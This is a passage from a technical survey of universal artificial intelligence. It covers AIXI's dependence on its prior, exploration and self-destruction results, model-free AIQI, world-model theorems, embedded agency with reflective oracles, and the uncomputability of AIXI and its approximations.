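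Another argument for AIXI used a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its expected discounted reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same universal machine, but it can score very badly if the test uses a different one. Whatever AIXI's first action is, one can choose the test's machine so that 99.9 per cent of the weight is on an environment where that action gives reward 0 forever and any other first action gives reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. There is also a test on which doing nothing gets very nearly the highest score.

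In 2009 Hutter wrote that AIXI "likely is the most intelligent general-purpose agent". He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the choice of machine, but had no proof. When he ranked his open problems by importance, he put this question last and the search for natural machines second. He was still making his general claim in 2012, but in 2015 he and Leike concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or subjective. They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but called it a relative theory of intelligence.

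The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is therefore true only in a limited sense. An agent that maximises expected reward using one machine's weighting of environments gets the top score on a test that uses the same weighting.

### Giving up too soon

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring even without a rigged machine. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and that without enough exploration it never loses the prior's bias.

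Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a prior that looks reasonable. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the second action never paying, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it starting to pay at step i, counting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

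At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile. There is a 1/4 chance that it already pays 1, so one try has an expected value of at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is now worth at most

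102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to the first action, which gives it no information about the second, so the calculation comes out the same at every later step. If the second action starts paying at step 1000, the agent never finds out.

A more patient agent also stops trying, only later. By the same calculation, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would stop after a failed try at step 1000. It stops because the chance of a discovery is then too small to justify what it would lose by looking, even though it reasons correctly and its prior gives every possible starting step a positive weight.

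### Exploring by sampling hypotheses

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. The simplest way is to take a random action with some probability, say 1/t at step t. But this can miss any feature of the environment that appears only at very rare moments, and some discoveries require a long series of actions in the right order.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between simple options. Their agent repeats three steps:

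1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all of the remaining discount weight.
3. Update the posterior with what happened, and draw again.

With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the next 59 steps contain 95 per cent of the weight. The agent requires a larger share of the weight as time goes on.

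In the box with two levers, an agent with p = 0.4 draws the good world 40 per cent of the time and then pulls the right lever. Otherwise it pulls the left lever for one horizon and draws again with the same odds. The chance that it has not pulled the right lever after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The method works in general because the posterior weight of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and following the policy that is best in it.

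Leike and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of this agent goes to zero in every environment of the class, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. The agent can still make serious mistakes infinitely often, provided that their probability goes to zero. They show that the agent is not strongly optimal, using an environment where it sometimes sets out towards a reward two steps away that turns out to be unavailable. It would do best to turn back after one step, but it is committed to the sampled policy and completes the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later described it as weakly optimal.

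The guarantee doesn't include a rate of learning. To prove a limit on the agent's total losses, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that switches to the best policy late can still get most of the value it would have had by following that policy from the start. The gap in average reward between the agent and the best policy then goes to zero, as it does for a self-optimising agent. The bad world of the two levers is not recoverable, because one pull ruins everything that follows.

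Sampling can also lose much more reward than a Bayesian agent would. Suppose there are 1001 levers. One is known to give a reward of 0.999, and one of the other 1000 gives 1 while the rest give 0. A moderately impatient Bayesian agent takes the 0.999 and misses out on a total of 1 over 1000 steps. The sampling agent searches for the lever that gives 1, and Leike and colleagues estimate that it loses about 500.

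The strong standard is attainable too. Leike and Hutter's 2015 table listed it as impossible, but the proof they cited applies only to policies that never act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the standard, provided the agent doesn't become more farsighted as it ages. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take a step of it. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero, but Inq still explores enough to learn what any course of action would bring.

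### What thorough exploration costs

A year later, the same three researchers proved that agents of this kind end up destroyed or incapacitated wherever the environment makes that possible. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try even things like jumping from a great height to see whether it can fly. One of the researchers had wondered about this as a child but never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful.

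To see why, suppose such an agent has tried some dangerous course of action n times and never tries it again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Some computable environment is identical to the real one up to the next try, and pays the maximum reward forever after it. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out, so if it were in that environment, it would be missing the maximum reward at every opportunity. That contradicts asymptotic optimality, which has to hold in every computable environment. The agent must therefore try the dangerous course of action again, and the argument then applies to the next try. (The proof assumes that the real environment never offers prospects close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found these could stop looking.)

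If each try has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1−ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, about 4 agents in 100,000 survive 1000 tries. The agent can survive indefinitely only if the opportunities for destruction run out. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world almost any useful ability includes the ability to destroy oneself. As an example, they note that mental hospitals worry about pens. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The result is slightly less severe for weakly optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may continue if they become sufficiently rare. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling and Inq both explore in the way that leads to this outcome.

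The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Most theoretical work on learning from rewards avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption may have misled researchers, because algorithms designed under it do not account for the kind of failure that matters most in dangerous environments.

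A proposed agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. For an agent that can be destroyed, doing at least as well as a mentor is a more sensible goal than asymptotic optimality. But the agent's safety depends on the mentor's knowledge of what not to try, and the theory doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from.

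### Optimal relative to what?

After these results, Hutter can still take his "easy way out" and call AIXI optimal by construction. He also proposed a relative standard, under which a Bayesian agent should have any desirable property that some policy has, but "should not be blamed for failing" at a task that no policy can solve.

This is a fair defence for the two levers, where every policy does badly in one of the worlds. It doesn't cover asymptotic optimality, which Inq achieves and AIXI does not. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes that failure look like a strength, and they write that it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it. Orseau's results therefore count less against AIXI than they first appear to, since a sensible agent in a dangerous world should not want the property they show it lacks.

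The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem for the defence. Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. An agent that never touches the right lever because it has good evidence of danger and one that never does so because of a dogma are both optimal by construction. "Maximise expected reward under a universal prior" therefore excludes no policy until someone has chosen the prior. Shannon's procedure for chess also needs the rules of the game from outside, but chess players agree on those. Leike and Hutter end their paper by asking what a good criterion of optimality for a generally intelligent agent would be, and refer to Hutter's 2009 list of open problems, which already included the question.

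AIXI specifies exactly which action is best for a given prior, set of rewards and horizon. That is an achievement, but it replaces the problem of choosing a policy with that of choosing a prior, and experience may never correct a bad choice. The calculation selects the left lever if p = 0.4 and the right lever if p = 0.6. An infinitely fast computer would confirm both answers, but neither it nor any number of pulls on the left lever would show which value of p to start from.

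## Whether the four steps can be kept apart, and the agent kept apart from its world

AIXI needs a prior over environments because it works by modelling its environment. Hutter's chain from induction to action assumes that good action always comes from such modelling. It also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. If either assumption fails, the chain may describe only one way of being intelligent.

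### Acting without a model

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. He divided each robot into activities instead of stages such as modelling and planning. One part might turn the robot away from nearby objects while another drives it towards open space. Each part reads the sensors and moves the wheels directly, and hardly communicates with the others. Such a robot has little need to store a picture of the room because it can look again at any moment.

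Critics thought Brooks rejected every kind of internal model. He called this criticism invalid in a later reply, which appears in the survey *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. He had rejected explicit goals and traditional models, in which the machine tracks a list of separate objects, but he allowed "partial models of the world". His approach suits an office, where the sensors show most of what matters, better than it suits Hutter's doctor, who can't see the results of both treatments before choosing one.

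In machine learning, a model-free agent learns how much reward tends to follow an action without learning what else the action does. A model-based rat in a maze would learn that the left passage leads to a junction with cheese to the right. A model-free rat would learn only that turning left at the start is usually followed by a reward. If both rats then found at the junction that someone had moved the cheese, the model-based rat could work out at once whether turning left was still worthwhile, while the model-free rat would have to try the whole route again to find out.

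In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee point out that every agent previously proved optimal in Hutter's general setting relies on a model of the environment. They construct one that doesn't, called AIQI. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses, but each hypothesis predicts only the return, which is the discounted total of the rewards from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI repeats three steps:

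1. For each possible action, average the hypotheses' forecasts of the return, using their current weights.
2. Take the action with the highest average. With a small fixed probability τ, choose an action at random instead.
3. Once enough rewards have arrived to calculate the return of an earlier action, update the weights with Bayes's rule.

Because of the delay in the last step, AIQI has to predict before some recent returns are complete. If it counts rewards over three steps, for example, the returns for steps 19 and 20 are still incomplete at step 21. Kim and Lee therefore use several predictors in rotation. With five of them, the predictor for step 21 uses the returns from steps 1, 6, 11 and 16, which are all complete, and a different predictor handles step 22.

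AIQI never simulates the environment or plans ahead. Kim and Lee nevertheless prove that for any tolerance ε above zero, one can choose its settings so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can meet this guarantee by counting rewards over 66 steps, rotating 104 predictors and acting at random once in 1000 steps. AIXI can't give this guarantee for tolerances below 1/4, because it never acts at random.

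In the box with two levers, where the right lever may ruin everything, AIQI's random actions at these settings make it pull that lever at least once every 2000 steps on average, however strong the evidence against doing so. AIQI therefore meets the standard in the way that worried Cohen and colleagues.

The proof also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include a correct account of the returns that its own future behaviour will bring, because the rewards that follow an action depend on what AIQI does next, which depends on its own forecasts. No ordinary list of programs is known to contain such an account. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that Kusum used for prediction.

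AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose staying outside a room gives a reward of 0.3. Inside, the left button gives 1 and the right button gives 0. AIQI watches a demonstrator who enters and presses the right button nine times out of ten. The average reward after entering is 0.1, so AIQI stays outside. A model-based agent would notice that the left button always gives 1, and would go in and press it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where AIXI, learning from the same record, would approach the best policy.

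AIQI shows that an agent can work without a model of its environment, but it still uses the four steps. It induces a rule for returns, predicts with it, decides by comparing the predictions, and acts.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A model is more useful to an agent that has many goals, because the same facts about the world can serve all of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough goals must have learned those facts, however its designers built it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state.

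Their theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, which means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads to some next state with probability p, anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate p with an error of at most

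√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.3 and an agent that is at least half as likely to succeed as the best one, the error is at most 0.09 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1001.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door sticks, so that each push opens it with probability 0.3. A robot has to push it ten times, closing it after each success. Before starting, the robot presses a green button or a red one. Green wins if the door opens at most r times, and otherwise red wins.

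| r | Chance that green wins | Chance that red wins | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at r = 3. If each push opened the door with probability 0.5, the agent would switch at r = 5. We can therefore estimate p, the probability that a push opens the door, from the switching point, and more pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late. If it only has to be 60 per cent as likely to win as a perfect agent, it may press green at r = 2, but not at r = 1.

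Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Given two levers, it would choose the first whether their chances of working were 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1. Even a far-sighted agent can be wrong about rare events. If an accident has probability p = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound allows an error of more than 0.004, so a competent agent could treat the accident as impossible.

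The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A sailor can use a tide table without knowing any astronomy, even though the table contains information about the moon's orbit. Still, the result is stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, according to which anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the older proof only establishes that the controller doesn't act at random. A controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model.

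One weakness is that the goals in the proof resemble exam questions about p. A robot could be excellent at opening doors and still be unable to compare the odds of three openings in ten with the odds of four. Cifuentes (2026) makes a similar observation in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* about his own proof, whose goals need only p and some arithmetic.

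Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the competence condition. They prove that, for every δ below 1, every agent that is less than optimal and acts only on the current state and the goal fails the condition on some sufficiently deep goal. Small errors can add up over many steps. An agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best one to complete each step is only 37 per cent as likely to complete 100 in a row. The proof leaves out agents with a memory, which deep goals often require, but the practical point seems right. An agent that shops online may predict exactly what happens when it clicks "log in" and be quite wrong about pages it never visits.

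Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, and prove that an agent's competence at goals about that transition guarantees an accurate estimate of its probability. Their test takes the true probability as an input, so the tester must already know it to check the agent's knowledge.

Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that act at random and to environments whose states the agent can't see directly. The second extension works even though all the states might look the same, because the goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. This applies to AIXI, since its rewards are part of what it observes.

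Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This need not contradict the result about AIQI, because the agents in their theorem pursue many goals in one environment, while AIQI pursues a single reward in a vast range of environments. If AIQI's designers changed what they rewarded, its old forecasts of the return would be of little use.

The four steps therefore look more like aspects of one competence than separate parts. AIQI reaches good decisions without predicting its observations, and in the door example, predictions can be recovered from decisions. This barely weakens Hutter's claim, because his formula defines which action is best, and an agent can choose that action without running the formula. But following the order of his chain, with induction and prediction solved first, is only one way to get an agent that acts well.

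### An agent inside its world

The boundary between agent and environment is harder to defend. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how she thinks. But a real agent is "embedded", meaning that it runs on a computer that is part of the world and obeys the same physics as everything else.

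AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, because its hypotheses are programs and no program computes AIXI's own actions. A world that contains a machine running AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses, and evidence can't add it.

AI safety researchers often illustrate the danger with an anvil. Suppose a robot that runs something like AIXI can drop an anvil on its own processor. The formula assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best action in every later cycle, whatever happens to the hardware, so the robot might drop the anvil just to see what happens. It can't learn by trying that the assumption is false, because it makes no observations after the anvil lands.

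This example is less decisive than it sounds, because AIXI's hypotheses include environments in which every reward is 0 once the anvil falls and later actions make no difference. To a planner, that is as bad as destruction. Smaller accidents, such as a knock that damages the camera, could raise the weight of these hypotheses, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, since the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. AIXI would also treat the damage as a strange fact about the outside world, because it has no hypothesis in which the processor makes its choices.

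In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treat this as one symptom of a larger problem. An embedded agent has no fixed boundary through which all its observations and actions pass. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. It can examine and alter itself, and its parts may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant regard these as gaps in our understanding of what an agent is, and faster computers would not fill them.

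### Two agents that predict each other

The same mismatch appears when two agents meet. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn about each other by Bayes's rule come to predict each other well and approach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. They assumed that each player starts by giving some positive weight to what the others will actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. Two AIXI agents don't satisfy this condition, because each is part of the other's environment but isn't a program, and so lies outside the other's hypotheses.

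Replacing AIXI with ordinary programs doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins if they match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna's predictor is a program, Ben can run it and show the opposite of what it predicts, as in Putnam's argument. If Anna also tries to run Ben's program, each has to wait for the other to finish.

Reflective oracles break this circle by answering borderline questions at random. In the heads-and-tails game, the only consistent answers have both players show heads half the time. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues used such an oracle in 2015 to define a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds with agents like itself. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. With an oracle that meets their conditions, several AIQI agents also end up close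 to a Nash equilibrium.

Someone also has to choose the oracle. If two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally consistent, and different oracles can select different sides. The agents will coordinate if they share an oracle, but the theory doesn't determine which one they should share.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat an opportunity to improve its own program.

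### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations, using Solomonoff's prior for the whole history. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and examine what can be proved about it.

Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple test environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns this rule. Their proof reuses Lattimore and colleagues' result about sequences in which every second symbol copies the one before it. Here the actions are the unpredictable symbols and the rewards are the copies. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes, because its hypotheses don't have to explain those actions.

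The failure occurs only when actions are chosen to mislead the predictor, but joint AIXI chooses its own. In this environment it should always choose 1, and the joint predictor would learn that sequence because it is computable. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce actions that mislead it. They show that normalising the predictor lets it learn any deterministic environment, even when actions are chosen to mislead it, but they leave environments that involve chance as an open problem. The usual complaints about AIXI therefore claim much more than these theorems support. The theorems concern what the agent can learn, not whether it would destroy itself.

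Because joint AIXI predicts its own actions, it also treats each action as evidence about the world, giving more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, build a theory around this effect in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent's own behaviour together. With reflective oracles, the true universe has a positive weight, and the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

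Under the theory, an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself may choose to cooperate. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so it is the standard choice in game theory. But an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects its copy to choose as it does. If it thinks the choices will match with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7.

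The link between the two players can come from the universal prior, without an extra assumption. A universe that runs one program twice takes fewer bits to describe than one that runs two unrelated programs, so the prior gives more weight to worlds whose inhabitants resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove this in a general form.

They also prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. This is a weak kind of success because, as with the levers, an agent may hold false beliefs about actions it never takes, and so keep following a poor policy.

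Philosophers still disagree about whether one's own choice should count as evidence in this way. In evidential decision theory, it does. In causal decision theory, only what the choice brings about counts, so one should defect even against a copy. A common objection to the evidential view uses the example of a gene that causes both a taste for coffee and a disease, while coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee would then be evidence of the disease, but giving it up would not prevent the disease. Supporters reply that someone who has already noticed the taste learns nothing more from drinking the coffee. Choosing between the two theories is also a conceptual question.

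### Gaps in the theory or limits of an ideal

An agent smaller than its world also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, and reflective oracles don't solve this problem. Suppose someone offers a bet on whether a very distant digit of π is even. The digit follows from the definition of π, so standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1, but a person with no time to calculate it would sensibly say one half. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. AIXI's definition assumes that the results of running every program are available, so it doesn't specify what to believe while a calculation is unfinished. An embedded agent's unfinished calculations include the ones that will determine its next decision.

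Demski and Garrabrant count logical uncertainty as a conceptual gap, and Hutter's own distinction gives them some support. The question is which odds are reasonable for someone who doesn't know the digit, not what the digit is.

A defender can reply that these are the limits of one idealisation. Physics students begin with frictionless planes, and this doesn't mean that physicists don't understand motion. AIXI likewise describes an idealised agent, with unlimited computing power and a mind that nothing can damage. With unlimited time, the agent has no logical uncertainty because it can calculate the digit.

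This reply works fairly well for logical uncertainty. If the ideal answer is the digit itself, finding the best odds to give before calculating it is a problem for the theory of approximation. But that makes a deep question one of the problems Hutter calls "only" computational.

The reply works less well for self-reference. More computing power would not put AIXI on its own list of hypotheses, because an agent that can outguess everything on a list cannot be on it. Researchers had to define new agents with reflective oracles to remove this mismatch. The definitions also differ on what an agent should do. An agent playing against its copy may cooperate under the 2025 theory, but defect if it treats its own choice as independent of the copy's.

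## Why the ideal agent cannot be computed and what its computable versions do

AIXI's formula adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given history. No program can do this sum, because no general method can tell which programs to include. On Hutter's account, this calculation is all that remains once someone accepts AIXI's definition and chooses a universal machine, a source of rewards and a horizon.

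### Why no program can do the sum

The simplest sum of this kind is M(1), the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to sequences beginning with 1. As with every value of M, a computer can only approach it from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding the weights of those whose first output symbol is a 1. At every stage, many programs have printed nothing yet. Some will print a 1 after another billion steps and others never will, so the computer can't determine how much the total will still rise.

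Anyone who knew M(1) to arbitrary accuracy could solve the halting problem. Suppose a programmer knows that M(1) lies between 0.3710 and 0.3715. She runs the programs until the total passes 0.3710, after which it can rise by less than 0.0005. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, or about 0.001, so if it has printed nothing by then, its output will never start with a 1. With more digits of M(1), she could do the same for longer programs. She could then test whether a program halts by adding an instruction to print a 1 when it does. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program can calculate M(1) to arbitrary accuracy.

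*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. The proof resembles Putnam's argument about predictors. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program, give a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and give a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in AIXI's prior, say 1/1000. While AIXI follows its own policy it receives only zeros, and its estimate of its future reward approaches the true value of 0, eventually dropping below 1/1000. But AIXI values a deviation at 1/1000 or more, because the environment that rewards deviation has predicted every reward correctly and so has lost no weight. AIXI would therefore choose to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

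### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable questions are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how often each question switches between "there is" and "for every". "Does this program stop?" means "Is there a step at which it stops?" A computer can confirm a yes by running the program until it stops, but it can't confirm a no this way. "Will this program go on printing forever?" means "For every number n, is there a step by which the program has printed n symbols?" Running the program can't confirm either answer. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem could confirm a no by finding a number of symbols that the program never reaches, but it still couldn't confirm a yes.

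Limit-computable answers are the highest level an ordinary computer can approach. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent has to be at this level or below to guide practical research. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem could approach answers one level higher in the same way. The table shows which level is enough to find AIXI's actions.

| | Fixed lifetime | Endless life, 2005 definition | Endless life, 2015 definition |
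|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly best actions | Limit-computable | One level above | Limit-computable |
| Exactly best actions | One level above | Two levels above | One level above |

Finding exactly the best action is harder because of ties. Suppose the left lever is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.6. A computer's estimates eventually stay in the correct order, so its guess at the best action settles. If both levers are worth exactly 0.65, the lever with the higher estimate may keep changing forever. An agent that accepts nearly the best action can avoid this by switching levers only when the other one looks better by more than, say, 0.01. Once the estimates have almost stopped moving, it stops switching. Leike and Hutter show that this tolerance can shrink towards zero over the agent's lifetime, so the agent loses very little value.

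The two definitions for an endless life differ in how they treat hypotheses that stop making predictions. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without giving any more. Hutter's 2005 definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end, so it values the first action at 0, and the agent chooses the second. To apply this definition, a computer would have to find out which programs go on forever, and waiting can't show that a program does or that it doesn't. The 2015 definition counts every reward that arrives, so the agent chooses the first action. It also lowers the difficulty of finding nearly best actions to the limit-computable level.

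Leike and Hutter adopted the new definition for that reason. They called the question of whether an environment should be able to end a philosophical debate and declined to discuss it. But the two definitions lead to different actions, so choosing between them is a conceptual matter. Wyeth and Hutter returned to it ten years later when they asked what the missing probability means.

Hutter's statements about AIXI seem to conflict if one ignores the horizon. In 2003 Hutter wrote that some algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action, although nobody can be sure when they have. In 2012 he called the actions limit-computable after fixing "any large finite lifetime". Leike and Hutter state in the abstract of their 2015 paper that AIXI is not limit-computable. The earlier claim is correct for a fixed lifetime if no two actions tie, or if a nearly optimal action is enough. Leike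 and Hutter prove the later claim only for infinite lifetimes under the 2005 definition, and only for certain universal machines. Their proofs do not settle whether exactly optimal actions over a fixed lifetime are limit-computable.

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment never ends, an ordinary program can find nearly the best actions by ignoring rewards so distant that they carry almost no weight. Planning is therefore slow but computable, and the uncomputable part of AIXI comes from induction.

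### Searching through programs and proofs

An agent has to act eventually, but Hutter wrote in 2003 that the guesses converge too slowly to be directly useful. A practical version needs a limit on its running time. The oldest method of this kind is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of length ℓ a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks their outputs. If some program of length ℓ would find and check the answer in time T, Levin search takes at most 2^ℓ × T.

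Levin search could need about 12 days to find an answer that a 20-bit program produces in one second. A 100-bit program is only about as long as a dozen characters of text, but there are about 10³⁰ candidates of that length, and the search could need 4 × 10²² years to find an answer that the right program produces in a second. The method also fails when checking an answer is as slow as finding it. An agent can't use it directly to choose actions, because no quick test shows whether an action was the best one.

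Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the checks with proofs. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

1. With 10 per cent of the time, go through all possible proofs in a formal system. Whenever one proves that some program always gives the specified answers and never exceeds a certain running time, add that program and its time limit to a list.
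2. With another 10 per cent, calculate what the time limits on the list come to for the input at hand.
3. With the remaining 80 per cent, run the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then start again for 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, changing to a better program when one turns up.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sums up the main idea as a search through proofs instead of programs. If a program p has a provable time limit t(x) on input x, the algorithm's running time is at most

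5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x, and the time limit is usually quick to calculate, so only the factor of 5 matters for large enough inputs. Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method needs only about n² log n steps. If one does, and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm is already at most five times slower than it on very large tables, even though nobody has found the method.

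The size of c makes the algorithm impractical. For a proof of L bits, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps, so a proof of 1000 bits, which would fit on two lines of text, makes c about 10³⁰⁹. Hutter called his estimates "tremendous" and warned against the usual notation for running times, which treats 10⁴² like any other constant. He also wrote that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Driving a car is one such problem, so somebody has to do the conceptual work of specifying it before the algorithm can be used.

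### A vote among programs

For agents, the ideal would be a program that needs time t per cycle and does at least as well as every other program that needs time t. Hutter doubted that one exists. No such predictor exists, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, a rival program can reverse any predictor's forecasts in about the same time. Hutter instead constructed AIXItl, which competes with all programs of up to ℓ bits that need at most t steps per cycle, but takes far longer than any of them.

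1. Write down every string of P bits, and keep those that prove that some program never overestimates the reward its actions will bring.
2. Discard the programs longer than ℓ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. If a program doesn't finish, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, see what happens, and go back to step 3.

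Without the proofs, a program that always output an estimate of a billion would win every vote. The proofs show that an estimate does not exceed the expected reward under the universal prior. Nobody can compute that quantity, but a program can approach it from below by adding up the contributions of the programs it has found so far. If it stops after a million steps and outputs the total, its estimate may be much too low but is provably not too high.

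The first two steps take about P² × 2^P operations, and each cycle afterwards takes about 2^ℓ × t. If ℓ is 100 and t is one second, AIXItl needs 4 × 10²² years for each action. The first two steps take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program itself.

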